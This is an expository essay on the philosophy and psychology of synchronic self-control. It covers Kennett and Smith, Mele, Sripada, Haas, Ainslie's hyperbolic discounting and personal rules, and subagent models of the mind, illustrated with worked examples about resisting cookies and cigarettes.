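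### Kennett and Smith: a helpful thought occurs to him

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith give up claim 2. They began in 1996 with Frog and Toad, two characters in a children's book who cannot stop eating cookies. In their account, Frog and Toad want to be healthy more than they want immediate pleasure, and they know that more cookies will not make them healthy. If they were fully rational about means and ends, they would want to stop more than they wanted to continue. But the sight and smell of fresh cookies make the pleasure more vivid than the thought of future health, so their desire to eat is stronger than it should be.

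Suppose Owen looks at his cookie and starts thinking of it as a lump of fat. He imagines the fat curdling in his stomach, and he no longer wants to eat. Kennett and Smith would say that he has controlled himself, although he did not call up the thought in order to resist. If he had, he would have needed a motive for calling it up, and the same puzzle would arise about that motive. The thought came to him because he tends to have such thoughts at such times, either by nature or because he trained himself earlier. A feeling of shame might have the same effect. In a 1997 reply, Kennett and Smith concluded that all synchronic self-control works like this, because someone who most wants to give in has no desire that could motivate an act of resistance.

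If they are right, the strength regress never starts, because it requires a strong enough motive behind every exertion of control, and a thought that simply occurs to Owen needs no motive. But Owen can then do very little. Haas, in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, objects that a person would have to acquire the right dispositions well before the temptation and then wait for them to produce the right thoughts. If Owen looks at the cookie and thinks only of butter, he can do nothing more to resist it.

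Sripada adds that resisting an urge feels like striving rather than waiting, and that people tell themselves to push the urge away. They can easily distinguish drifting through a daydream from adding two large numbers in their heads, and resisting a cookie is more like the addition. These feelings could be misleading, but Henden (2008), in *What is Self-Control?*, has an argument that does not depend on them alone. He grants that a thought about fat can occur to someone unintentionally. But the smell of the cookie keeps drawing Owen's attention back to how good it would taste, so Owen has to redirect his attention forcefully to keep thinking about the fat. That takes mental effort, and Henden argues that people make an effort intentionally, to get what they want in the face of resistance.

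Experiments also provide evidence that people can change their emotional reactions on purpose. Sripada describes a type of brain-imaging study, repeated in various forms several dozen times, in which participants look at pictures that reliably provoke fear or disgust. The experimenters first teach them techniques such as reinterpreting a picture or viewing it as a detached observer would. Just before each picture, they signal whether participants should use the technique or simply look. Greater activity in a network of prefrontal regions is associated with less activity in regions involved in emotion, milder reported feelings and weaker bodily signs of arousal. Since participants don't know which instruction is coming, Sripada concludes that they must start the technique intentionally when they see the signal.

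This is good evidence against the idea that such thoughts only happen to people, but weaker evidence about Owen. Someone in a scanner probably has no strong wish to keep feeling disgusted, so following the instruction does not go against what she most wants. Owen would have to use the technique on the desire he is most inclined to satisfy at that moment.

### Mele: a weak motive is enough for a small action

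Alfred Mele thinks Owen can resist what he wants most. In Mele's example, Ian is watching golf on television when he believes he should be painting a shed. He orders himself to get up, and he does. Ian's desire to watch television is stronger than his desire to paint, but he can watch television and give himself an order at the same time. His desire to give the order therefore competes directly only with a desire not to give it, which may be very weak. Kennett and Smith rejected this solution, but Mele (1998) defended it and argued that theirs was problematic.

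Owen's small action could be to picture the cookie as fat, this time on purpose. Suppose his desire to eat has strength 10 and his desire to abstain has strength 7. He also has a desire of strength 2 to picture the fat, and no desire not to. He can picture the fat while reaching for the cookie, so he does both. The picture then reduces his desire to eat from 10 to 6, below the strength of his desire to abstain.

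| What is at issue | Desire for | Desire against | What Owen does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating the cookie, at first | 10 | 7 | Reaches for it |
| Picturing the cookie as fat | 2 | 0 | Pictures it |
| Eating the cookie, afterwards | 6 | 7 | Puts it back |

In each row Owen does what he most wants to do, given the alternatives. Mele keeps claim 2, because Owen pictures the fat on purpose. Mele also keeps claim 1 if it covers only actions that compete with each other. He gives up the assumption that the only thing people can do intentionally at a given time is what they most want to do. He also has to weaken claim 3, because Owen acts against his strongest desire while it is strongest, but by the time he puts the cookie back, eating it is no longer what he most wants.

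This answers the strength regress directly, because a motive of 2 is enough to defeat a desire of 10. The motive only has to get Owen to form the disgusting image. The image then reduces his craving by 4 because of how such images affect appetite, however weakly he wanted to form it. Nothing opposed this motive, so he did not need self-control to acquire it, and a passing wish would have been enough. The chain of efforts therefore ends in an ordinary motive, because acquiring that motive takes no further act of self-control.

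But the 0 in the table may be unrealistic. Picturing fat threatens Owen's enjoyment of the cookie, so his desire to eat it gives him a reason not to picture fat. Suppose that a desire passes on its full strength to desires for whatever helps satisfy it. Owen then has a desire of strength 7 to picture the fat, from his desire to abstain, and a desire of strength 10 not to, from his desire to eat. He therefore doesn't picture the fat, and he eats the cookie. According to Sripada, Mele acknowledges that self-control of this kind would be impossible if the stronger desire passed on its full strength.

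If both desires pass on the same fraction of their strength, the desire to eat, at 10, will still pass on more than the desire to abstain, at 7. If the desire to picture fat, which has a strength of 2, comes entirely from the desire to abstain, then that desire has passed on two sevenths of its strength, or about 29 per cent. The desire to eat must pass on less than 20 per cent, because otherwise the desire not to picture fat will be at least as strong as the desire to picture it.

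Mele attributes the difference to attention. A desire gains strength when the person represents its object vividly, as the smell of bacon strengthens a desire for a bacon cheeseburger. Ian's mind is on the golf, and he gives little thought to the advantages of not giving himself an order. When he thinks of giving the order, he may also think of how a freshly painted shed would surprise his wife. Similarly, Owen may be so absorbed in the cookie that he barely considers his reasons for not forming a mental picture. Sripada finds this explanation odd because Owen was tempted by attending narrowly to whatever looked attractive, and people usually think that willpower involves taking a broader view.

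It is odd, but it may be true of many cases. The more serious worry is that Owen does not control where his attention happens to be. If his desire not to picture the fat has a strength of 3, he cannot begin there. He might begin with something less likely to stop him from eating the cookie, such as glancing at the window, and then find it easier to picture the fat. Mele's solution works as long as Owen wants to take some useful action more than he wants not to. If his craving makes him too reluctant to take any such action, he will eat the cookie, which seems to be how temptation sometimes goes.

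Henden doubts that self-control requires even a weak desire of the right kind. He argues that severely depressed people who do not care how their lives go still control themselves occasionally. He thinks an intention may keep some influence after the desire behind it has gone, as long as the person does not reconsider it. If Owen became depressed and stopped caring about his health, he might keep refusing cookies because he had once decided to. Mele could reply that Owen must still care a little, and that a desire with a strength of 2 is weak. Henden thinks requiring such a desire makes the depressed person a passive victim who has to wait for it to come back, though he admits that his criticisms are not conclusive.

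Sripada's main objection is that Mele can explain how a person stops wanting something most, but not how a person resists a desire that remains strongest. Suppose Owen sits beside the cookie for five minutes, wants it more than anything throughout, and never reaches for it. Sripada calls this full-blooded willpower. Haas thinks Sripada somewhat overstates the limits of Mele's view, which can explain some cases in which the person never starts to give in, but agrees that it cannot explain sustained resistance of this kind. Mele's best reply would be that no one has shown the craving to be strongest for the whole five minutes, since Owen may repeatedly push it down and feel it rise again.

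### Sripada: deliberation has motives of its own

To allow for full-blooded willpower, Sripada gives up the assumption that all of a person's desires compete in the same way. He divides motivation into two systems. A person uses the deliberative system to weigh considerations and judge what to do, and it produces desires that match the judgment. The emotional system includes fear, anger, hunger and craving. It reacts quickly and automatically, and its desires often persist even when the person judges them mistaken. Only desires in the deliberative system can motivate a person to use willpower or count against using it.

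Suppose, then, that Owen's deliberative system contains a desire of 7 to abstain and a desire of 3 to avoid a tiring struggle. His craving of 10 belongs to the emotional system, so it is not weighed against them. He will try to resist, because 7 is more than 3. The craving can still affect what he does, since it may be so sudden that he eats before he has thought about it. And if he knows from experience that he will struggle and lose, his wish to avoid the struggle may lead him not to try.

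Sripada argues that Owen's attempt to resist can succeed even if his craving is stronger than his desire to abstain, because that desire sets off mental processes that can weaken or block a craving, and these processes have a power of their own. Similarly, a man who wants to raise a heavy load can press a button to make a forklift raise it. His desire explains why he pressed the button, but the forklift supplies the power to lift the load. Suppose Owen's mental processes can block a desire with a strength of up to 12 on Monday, but a drug reduces this limit to 8 on Tuesday. He resists on Monday and eats the cookie on Tuesday, though he wants to abstain just as much on both days.

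Sripada credits a similar idea to Randolph Clarke, who gave the Law of Desire its name. If two jets of air blow at a ping-pong ball from opposite sides, the ball will move away from the stronger jet unless the table slopes steeply enough towards that jet. For Sripada, the slope represents the processes that regulate desires.

This also answers the strength regress, though differently from Mele. Owen's motive can be weaker than his craving, because it only has to start a process that can match the craving. However, that process has limits Owen did not choose, and if he has skipped breakfast and lunch, the craving may be too strong for it. Part of the question about strength is therefore about Owen's mental capacities rather than his motives, and that part seems more like a question about muscles or memory than about the will.

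R. Jay Wallace raises a version of the regress objection that this may not seem to answer. If desires cause all intentional actions, he argues, then they also cause acts of self-control. People find themselves with desires, so whether Owen controls himself depends on something he does not control. Wallace concludes that people must have a capacity for choice that their desires do not constrain. Altehenger, defending the divided mind, replies that Wallace's complaint is fair when cravings cause an action, because a craving agrees with a person's judgment only by luck. But deliberative desires have the function of turning judgments into action, and they also help people reach those judgments, for example by keeping their minds on the question while a doughnut distracts them. An action that such desires cause is a good example of the person acting.

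Altehenger's reply shows that not every desire is an alien force. But Owen did not choose to have such strong deliberative desires, so step 7 of the regress objection stands. Wallace's alternative is no better. He thinks that someone who gives in could have resisted with all the same desires, thoughts and dispositions. Henden asks what would explain why the person attends to the cookie when giving in and to the reasons against it when resisting. Wallace seems to have no answer, just as Reid had none when asked why an agent used his power one way rather than another.

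Haas objects that Sripada does not explain how conflicts between the two systems are resolved. If each can produce its own desire to act, Owen might decide both to eat the cookie and not to eat it. Altehenger's statement of the theory partly answers this objection. On her account, a person acts on her strongest deliberative desire when she successfully exercises self-control, and otherwise on her strongest desire of any kind. That prevents the contradiction, but success still depends on the power of the regulating processes, which nobody has measured independently of whether people succeed.

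### Haas: nobody resists their strongest desire

Haas rejects claim 3 because of decision-making research in psychology, neuroscience and computer science. According to this research, people have at least three systems for making choices. A hardwired system automatically approaches rewards and avoids punishments. A deliberative system represents possible sequences of actions and searches for the best one, as a chess player does when thinking several moves ahead. A habitual system stores how well each action has turned out, so that a Londoner can take the best route home without comparing the alternatives.

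Experimenters can tell habits from deliberate choices by making a reward less desirable, for instance by overfeeding an animal that has learned to work for food. If the animal stops working, it was acting on the present value of the food; otherwise, it was acting out of habit. Researchers have found both patterns in humans and other animals.

How the systems share control matters most for Owen. On the model Haas adopts, each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy then completes its evaluation, and the others drop out. If Owen has a cookie with his coffee every afternoon, the habitual system will probably take over, and he will eat the cookie. In an unfamiliar café, the deliberative system would be more likely to take over. It could do so even if another system placed a higher value on its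 favoured option, because the systems compete on estimated accuracy, not value.

Haas proposes that instead of speaking of Owen's strongest desire, we speak of the option that the winning system values most. Once a system has won, nothing can override it, so Owen will try to take that option unless something accidentally interferes. He can therefore never resist his strongest desire, though he can resist a very strong one if the deliberative system wins while he has a powerful craving. Haas thinks that most people mean no more than this by self-control, and that they will plan better if they know its limits.

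The account removes the strength regress, since Owen does not need a motive to make one system win. But if the losing systems drop out, it is hard to see why Owen needs so much effort to go on refusing after he has decided. Haas acknowledges that other researchers have proposed different rules for sharing control, and that there is evidence that the systems influence one another before one of them wins. The argument also assumes that theories of action should systematically incorporate the best available science, a principle Haas favours but does not defend.

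### A skill that good self-controllers seldom use

If Owen became better at controlling himself, he might spend less time resisting cookies. Aristotle distinguished the continent person, who has bad desires and resists them, from the temperate person, who does not have them. Many philosophers and psychologists equate being self-controlled with being continent. Haug argues in *Resolving Two Tensions in (Neo-)Aristotelian Approaches to Self-control* that this is a mistake if self-control includes preventing desires from arising. He imagines a woman called Indy who is prone to many temptations and not especially good at resisting them, but so good at avoiding them that she never has to. When she notices a chocolate bar on the kitchen counter, she turns her attention to a crossword before she starts to want the chocolate.

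Sripada's later work, as Haug summarises it, treats self-control as the skilled performance of many small mental actions over time, such as shifting attention or suppressing a thought. This seems to describe Owen's five minutes more realistically than one continuous act of will does, and it fits Mele's picture of small actions with large effects. But Sripada thinks that self-control always takes mental effort and can only oppose a desire the person has now. On this view, a smoker who takes a pill that painlessly removes all future cravings has not exercised self-control. Haug agrees that the pill case is different, but notes that Indy makes the same sort of effort when she turns to her crossword as she would if she already wanted the chocolate. It would be strange to deny that this is self-control just because she did it ten seconds earlier.

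Haug also reports evidence on self-control and well-being. Studies have long linked high scores on general measures of self-control with better health, greater wealth and more happiness. But Grund and Carstens (2019) found that people who described effortful control as typical of their lives reported less satisfaction and fewer positive feelings, and felt worse while exerting it. A 2020 study of 463 undergraduates found no significant correlation between the ability to inhibit responses and measures of psychological adjustment. These findings suggest that the advantages of being self-controlled do not come mainly from struggling successfully against temptation. They do not show that resisting temptation makes people unhappy, because people with stronger cravings or harder lives may have more to resist and also other reasons to be unhappy.

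Skill can replace strength, which is important for the strength regress. A beginner may notice his craving only when it has reached a strength of 10. With more skill, he might notice it at 3, when turning away takes little motivation, or arrange his thoughts so that it never gets that strong. How far people can develop this skill through practice is a separate question.

### Self-control against one's better judgment

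So far, Owen has been trying to do what he thinks best. Now suppose he enters a cookie-eating contest to impress his friends, although he thinks it's stupid. After the fifteenth cookie he feels sick and badly wants to stop, but he fixes his mind on the next bite and keeps going. He appears to be using the same abilities as before, but against his own judgment.

Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that such cases are common and count as self-control. Mele described a youth called Bruce, who joins his friends in breaking into a house against his better judgment and has to master his fear to go through with it. Koi adds a professional athlete who has concluded that she should retire because of her injuries but keeps up her painful training, strict diet and sleep schedule, and an office worker who wants to defend his female colleagues when their boss abuses them but forces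 himself to stay silent, and despises himself for it. People also have to control themselves when they have made a decision without working out which option is better. Koi therefore defines self-control as whatever people use to keep their behaviour in line with an intention when they have a competing motive, whether or not they think well of the intention.

Henden had rejected this description of Bruce. In his view, self-control is control by the self, which consists of the desires and values a person endorses and would defend with reasons. On this view, Bruce controls his actions but not himself, although he may be using willpower. The disagreement is partly about words, since Henden and Koi both think Bruce has some ability he could have used for a better purpose.

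This is a more serious problem for Sripada. He claims that willpower only ever works in one direction and counts this in favour of his theory. Nobody, he says, overcomes a strong desire to stay on a diet by ordering himself to eat the cake, because willpower cannot be used in the service of a craving. But the contest seems to be such a case. Sripada also holds that people can form an intention only if they judge that the action is the thing to do, so he would have to say that Owen thought the contest a good idea when he entered it. Perhaps he did, for a moment. This is harder to believe of the office worker, who regards all his reasons for staying silent as excuses even while he stays silent. Sripada could keep the division between systems and allow deliberative motives to depart from judgment, but then the power to resist would no longer guarantee that people are governed by reason. Bruce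 is the reverse of Butler's conscience, because he has considerable power over himself and uses it to do something he does not think he should do.

### Is the strongest desire simply the one that wins?

Everyone in this dispute relies on the idea of a strongest desire, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. If the strongest desire is by definition the one a person acts on, then claim 1 is true whatever Owen does, but it is also empty, as Reid complained. Altehenger's understanding of the law is close to this. She takes it to be a claim about concepts that follows naturally from the popular views that an event counts as an intentional action only if desires cause it in the right way, and that desires differ in their power to cause action.

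Sripada understands strength as a disposition, which a desire can have without showing it. A porcelain vase wrapped in Styrofoam is still fragile, and a craving can still be Owen's strongest desire when something blocks its effect. A desire is stronger if it tends to do more to attract attention, make its object appealing and influence the processes that select actions. Whether people always act on their strongest desire is then an empirical question, and Sripada thinks they do not.

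Sripada's best evidence comes from exposure therapy, a treatment for anxiety in which patients face what they fear until the fear subsides. His example is Paul, who turned down his dream job because he could only get to the office in a glass lift. During the sessions, Paul rates his distress at 70 to 80 on a scale where 100 is the worst he can imagine. His therapist tells him not to calm himself down, because the treatment works only if he feels the fear. Paul stays anyway, and after a dozen sessions he climbs down a fire escape from the top of a twenty-storey building. Sripada argues that throughout each session, Paul's strongest desire is to get away.

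A defender of the law can reply that Paul's ratings measure how bad he feels, and that someone can feel terrible while doing what he most wants, which in this case is to be cured. To decide between them, we would need to measure the strength of Paul's desires without relying on either his distress or what he eventually does. Nobody in this debate has such a measure. Sripada himself says we may not be able to list all the powers that make up a desire's strength until we have a complete science of desire. Haas offers a scientific replacement for strength, but the meaning of "winning" in that model ensures that people act on what the winning system values. Experiments can, however, test whether the brain really shares out control in that way.

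So the version of the law that seems certain is true by definition, and the version that experiments could test is unproven and may be false. Neither is enough to support the strength regress. If Owen leaves the cookie, then by definition he had a strong enough motive, but that motive need not have been scarce or have come from earlier self-control. If strength can instead be measured separately, then resolve may well be scarce, as the regress requires, but Owen's resolve may not have to be stronger than his craving.

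## Bargaining views: self-control without a ruling part

Sripada explained Owen's resistance to the cookie by separating deliberation from craving and giving deliberation a power of its own. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who designed the first experiments on what he calls hyperbolic discounting, explains self-control without that separation. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) and a series of later papers, he argues that all of a person's motives compete in a single marketplace, that no part of her stands above the competition, and that she takes whichever option promises her the most reward at the moment of choice. On his view, the apparent governing will is a settlement among her interests, by which he means groups of motives that favour a particular kind of reward. Ruth, for example, has an interest in smoking tonight and another in having healthy lungs next year.

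The regress objection assumes a governing part that acts on desires. If there is no such part, nobody has to explain what governs it. But Ainslie still has to explain how Ruth ever refuses a cigarette when smoking it is the more attractive option.

### Why a nearby reward looks larger

People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. In standard economic theory, discounting is exponential, so each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Someone who discounts this way never changes her mind merely because time has passed. If she prefers the larger of two rewards a month ahead, she still prefers it on the day. According to the review of Ainslie's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such a theory seems to give the will no role.

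Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that value instead falls along a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience. A hyperbola drops more steeply than an exponential curve at first and then more gradually, so distant rewards keep more of their value.

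Suppose Ruth goes to a party every ten days and swims three days after each one. Smoking at a party is worth 50 to her, and swimming with clear lungs is worth 100. She decides the day before each party whether to buy cigarettes, and her discount rate, k, is 1 per day. Smoking is one day away, so it is now worth 50 / (1 + 1), or 25. The swim is four days away and now worth 100 / (1 + 4), or 20, so she buys the cigarettes.

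Ten days earlier, she would have decided differently. Smoking was then eleven days away and worth about 4.2, while the swim was fourteen days away and worth about 6.7. The two are worth the same two days before the party, and after that smoking is worth more. Ruth has learned nothing new about cigarettes or swimming. On this account, she can sincerely plan to stop and then sincerely prefer to smoke, without any division between reason and passion.

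### Choosing for a whole series

Now suppose that, the day before the first party, Ruth has to make one decision covering four parties in a row. She adds up what each policy is worth to her at that moment.

| Party | Days until smoking / swimming | Smoking | Swimming with clear lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 / 4 | 25.00 | 20.00 |
| Second | 11 / 14 | 4.17 | 6.67 |
| Third | 21 / 24 | 2.27 | 4.00 |
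| Fourth | 31 / 34 | 1.56 | 2.86 |
| Total | | about 33.0 | about 33.5 |

Smoking has the higher value in the first row, but the larger rewards have the higher total value. At a distance, the swim is always worth more than the cigarette, and hyperbolic discounting preserves enough of that distant value for the sum to outweigh smoking's advantage in the first row.

Exponential discounting would not have this effect. If each day of delay cut a reward's value by a quarter, smoking at the first party would be worth 37.5 and the swim about 31.6. Both values would shrink in the same proportion for each later party, so smoking would also be worth more over the whole series, at about 39.7 compared with 33.5 for swimming.

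The later swims were always worth something to Ruth. She has only counted them together, without adding a new motive for abstaining. This matters for the strength regress because her strength to abstain comes from ordinary rewards, not from earlier self-control.

But Ruth can do better by smoking at the first party and abstaining at the other three. By the same arithmetic, this plan is worth about 38.5, more than either policy in the table. It is the smoker's familiar plan to stop tomorrow. Unless something prevents Ruth from choosing it, the totals will make no difference to what she does.

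### Personal rules

Ainslie answers that Ruth has to predict what she will do at the later parties, because she cannot simply decide it. What she does now is some of her best evidence. If she smokes tomorrow because the party is special, she can expect to find the next one special too. She then has much less reason to expect the later swims. If she sees tomorrow's choice as a test case in this way, she has a personal rule, and the whole series is at stake each time she applies it.

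He compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When they play repeatedly, fear of retaliation can keep them honest. Ruth's later self will not punish her for smoking tomorrow, but she will have less reason to abstain if she no longer believes that she will keep it up, because a single refusal achieves very little.

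A thought experiment that Ainslie takes from his co-author Monterosso isolates this motive. Suppose an angel tells Ruth that she will smoke a packet a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. Refusing a cigarette now seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after tonight, whatever she does, one cigarette seems harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only if her future is still open, which suggests that tonight's choice matters to her as a precedent. The example works well for harms that build up gradually, but less well for someone who has promised her daughter not to smoke tonight, since she would have a reason to refuse in both cases.

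The party example also shows how much Ruth's choice depends on her confidence that she will keep her rule. Buying the cigarettes gains her 5, the difference between 25 and 20. Abstaining at the three later parties is worth about 5.5 more to her than smoking at them. So even if she is now certain she will keep her rule, she will buy the cigarettes unless a lapse would reduce her confidence by more than nine tenths. If she takes ten parties into account, abstaining at the later nine is worth about 9.9 more than smoking, and she will abstain now if a lapse would halve her confidence. If she already expects to fail, she loses little by buying the cigarettes.

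The temptation is also much greater at the party itself, when smoking is worth 50 and the swim only 25. The series of four now favours smoking by about 58.5 to 39.3. Ruth would have to include about two hundred further parties, or five and a half years of them, before the larger rewards were worth more in total again. Hyperbolic totals keep growing as the series gets longer, so a rule that covers enough parties can in principle outweigh even this temptation. A rule that covers only the next month will not, so Ruth would be wise to apply it the day before.

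Rules also need clear boundaries. A bright line separates smoking from not smoking, but everyone has to eat, and one diet looks much like another. Ainslie suggests that this is why most smokers eventually quit for good, while only about five per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The comparison fits his theory, but dieters also face a hunger that does not fade after a few months.

Michael Bratman and others have proposed that people resist temptation by not reconsidering their plans. Ainslie replies that people sometimes do reconsider a plan while tempted, with both options in full view, and still keep it. He also rejects models in which a farsighted planner controls a shortsighted doer, because the same interest can play either role. A man who wants revenge on a rival is a doer from the standpoint of his long-term friendships, but he also has to plan against his urge to strike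 too early and against the panic that might stop him from striking at all. If planning belonged to a special part of the mind, it would be hard to see how his desire for revenge could do it.

In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie allows that people also use a second method, suppression, in which they keep their attention off a temptation or avoid weighing it. He compares the two methods to two ways of saving an unpopular measure in a legislature. Its supporters can attach it to a larger and more popular bill, as Ruth does when she treats tonight's refusal as part of a series. They can also decline to let their opponents speak while they hold the floor, which corresponds to suppression. Suppression is unstable because sooner or later the person asks herself whether it is worth the trouble.

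### What the rules cost

Since Ruth's rule depends on what counts as a lapse, it gives her a reason to look for exceptions. She might tell herself that New Year's Eve doesn't count, or that she is on holiday. Ainslie thinks whether people give in often depends more on this sort of rationalising than on how near the temptation is. Most temptations are available without much delay, so the person mainly has to decide whether she can indulge without damaging the rule.

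If she lapses, she has a motive not to notice. Admitting that she smoked last night would lower her confidence, so she may forget it or decide that a few puffs of someone else's cigarette were not smoking. If she fails repeatedly in one kind of situation, she may give up there to protect the rule elsewhere. She then says that she has to smoke after a meal, as though it were a symptom rather than a choice.

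Successful self-control can become compulsive. Ruth can't be sure how she will later judge a borderline case, such as standing with the smokers outside, so it is safer to stay indoors. After a while, going outside at all may begin to look like a lapse, and she has to avoid that too. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie says that the most effective way of making one's choices consistent has compulsive side effects. A person may end up so concerned with precedent that she cannot enjoy a harmless exception. This excess is to be expected if control comes from the fear of setting precedents, but it would be puzzling if control came from a wise ruler in the soul, since more control should then mean better government.

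### How good is the evidence?

There is strong evidence that people and animals become less patient as a reward approaches. Ainslie cites studies in which people chose $50 after one year over $100 after three, but often lost that preference when both payments were delayed by another three years. Pigeons show the same change over much shorter times. They also sometimes peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a small immediate portion of food and a larger delayed one. Since pigeons have no theories about willpower, the pattern is unlikely to come from culture or from guessing what the experimenter wants.

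It is less certain that the curve is a hyperbola. Ainslie reports that when researchers analyzed adults' financial choices individually, exponential curves fit about half of the adults better. He replies that these people were presumably hyperbolic discounters as children and learned to compensate. He may be right, since young children and animals do discount steeply. But if hyperbolic choices support the theory and exponential choices are taken to show that people have learned to compensate, adults' choices about money can hardly count against it.

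The economist David Laibson proposed a rival account that keeps the exponential curve but adds a sudden extra attraction for rewards that are about to arrive. This also predicts changes of preference, but Ainslie objects that it makes bundling far too weak. Suppose a series of rewards worth 10 each arrives ten days apart, and both curves are set so that the first reward is worth 1 from ten days away. Four rewards together are then worth about 1.11 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbolic one. Ten are still worth only 1.11 on the exponential curve, but 3.08 on the hyperbolic one. Ainslie concedes in a footnote that bundling could work on Laibson's account for someone who already discounted distant rewards very little, but he regards such patience as an achievement that a theory of self-control has to explain. This seems right about children, but it means that an adult's greater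 patience over a bundle does not by itself favour either curve.

In the main experiment on bundling, in 2001, the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a series of five choices between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. Many more students took the larger amounts when they had to choose for the whole series at once than when they chose each time. The experimenters told a third group, who also chose each time, that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose in future. This group's patience fell between that of the other two. Results were similar when the rewards were slices of pizza. In 2003 Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats choosing between amounts of sugar water were also more patient when one choice covered three trials.

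These experiments support two separate claims. The results with rats suggest that bundled rewards add up without reflection, but the experimenters made the bundles. Only the third group of students tested whether people become more patient when they see a choice as a precedent, and those students may also have inferred from the suggestion which answer the experimenters hoped for. A later study found that such a suggestion made smokers more patient but not non-smokers. Ainslie says that the non-smokers may already have been controlling their impulses. That is possible, but he offers this explanation after the fact. He calls controlled research on the question tenuous but promising, and thinks the best evidence for his theory may be that it requires fewer assumptions than its rivals.

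Ainslie's 2021 article appeared with twenty-six commentaries, and in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021) he found no apparent disagreement that people discount rewards hyperbolically. Some commentators did object to the wider theory. Khalil (2021), in *Is “willpower” a scientific concept?*, considers the contrast between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards a faulty framework for explaining self-control. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, dispute Ainslie's claim that keeping a rule can be effortless. Ainslie's best example is a study of Orthodox Jewish smokers who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining then takes little effort. Massin and Gauchot hold that such cases are habits formed by earlier effort. If they are right, Ruth's rule may need some effort in its early months that the table's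 totals do not include.

### Subagents and personas

In Ainslie's account, interests compete for a single kind of reward. Other writers divide the mind into parts with their own goals. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the mind as a collection of subagents with "no straightforward hierarchy". The neural pattern behind a habit can be a subagent, so a subagent need not resemble a small person.

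Sotala draws on a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Various brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action, and a strong bid inhibits the others until one action wins. Suppose you look at your phone whenever you are bored, although you think it would be better to let your mind wander. At first the habit nearly always wins. If you practise noticing the urge, a more goal-directed system can bid for the alternative. When the alternative turns out to be pleasant, learning gives it more weight, until it wins without help.

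Some bids count for more than others. Sotala takes the idea of protectors, subagents that block whatever once led to disaster, from a form of psychotherapy called Internal Family Systems. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with anyone was unsafe. As an adult he agrees to far too much, so he begins to avoid people who might ask him for things. When that is not enough, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each protector deals with a problem that the previous one caused. Eric's behaviour has some order, but nobody planned it and it serves him badly.

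On this view, akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, is disagreement among subagents. Sotala says that people fail to change a habit because some of their subsystems are not convinced that the change would be an improvement. This explanation is plausible for Eric, whose fear of refusing people once made sense. It is less plausible for Ruth, because nicotine strengthens her smoking habit whether or not smoking is good for her. The strength of her urge to smoke is therefore poor evidence that any part of her has a good reason to keep smoking.

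In a comment below the post, Sotala comes closer to Ainslie. He says that some subagents gain influence when a person is afraid or sexually aroused, so people need principles that all their subagents can broadly accept. Otherwise the strongest subagent at a given moment might do something the others would immediately undo. Sotala does not explain what would make a temporarily powerful subagent follow such a principle. Ainslie does, because on his theory a person who breaks the rule now loses something she values now.

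Talk of parts also raises the question of what they are parts of. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, distinguishes a persona from a substrate. A persona, like a personality or a set of values, emerges from mental processes. The substrate is whatever underlies those processes and makes them possible. Several personas can conflict within one substrate, and Roelofs recommends that they coexist democratically. The distinction explains how Ruth can be divided and still be one person, but not how she governs herself, because Leontius also had a single substrate when he ran up to the corpses.

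### Who sees the choices as a series?

Ruth's rule works only if she sees tomorrow's cigarette as one of many. Someone might suspect that whatever sees it this way is the governing part again. Bermúdez presses a version of this point in *Willpower needs tactical skill*. He says that Ainslie leaves open how people pick the right form of willpower for a situation. The tactical skill he thinks they need sounds very much like a supervisor, since it detects when willpower is called for, selects a method and monitors its use.

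Ainslie's theory implies an answer, because he holds that people choose their methods of control by expected reward, as they choose everything else. Ruth's interest in her health gives her a motive to look for rules, and her interest in smoking gives her one to look for loopholes. She uses the same intelligence for both. Metcalfe and Jacobs, in *Stress and imagining future selves*, argue that resolve centrally involves access to one's future selves, but a smoker could also use this ability to look forward to her next cigarette. An ability can be necessary for self-control without being in charge, as with Ruth's memory, which she needs to keep a rule but which nobody thinks governs her.

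This reply would fail if Ruth could believe whatever was most rewarding at the moment, since she would then always conclude that tonight was an exception. Ainslie accepts that people deceive themselves in this way, but there are limits. Ruth has either smoked at the last three parties or not, and a strong craving does not change her record. Her predictions have to fit that record to some extent, so it can restrain her without anyone enforcing it.

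Appealing to Ruth's record makes the explanation circular. She abstains partly because she expects to go on abstaining, and she expects this partly because she has abstained before. A circular account of strength seemed hopeless, but this circle is less troubling because the force comes from the rewards, and confidence only determines whether Ruth can count on receiving them. Still, the same desires can lead to two stable outcomes, since Ruth will keep her rule and stay confident if she starts out confident, but will break it and have good reason to be discouraged if she starts out discouraged.

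Which of them Ruth becomes depends on how she started. Ainslie says that everyone starts out under social pressure as a child, and that parents are the first to reward people for choosing by category. So her first successes require no self-control of her own, which ends the strength regress. They are also largely a matter of luck, as Paul Edwards would have pointed out.

### A truce and a constitution

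Ainslie's account could describe how the disagreeing brain halves in Korsgaard's example reach an agreement. His personal rules are also general, as she thinks principles must be, and he gives a practical reason for this: a rule puts the whole series of cigarettes at stake rather than just one. Jeremy, Korsgaard's example of a democratic soul, has no such rule, and his desires just take turns.

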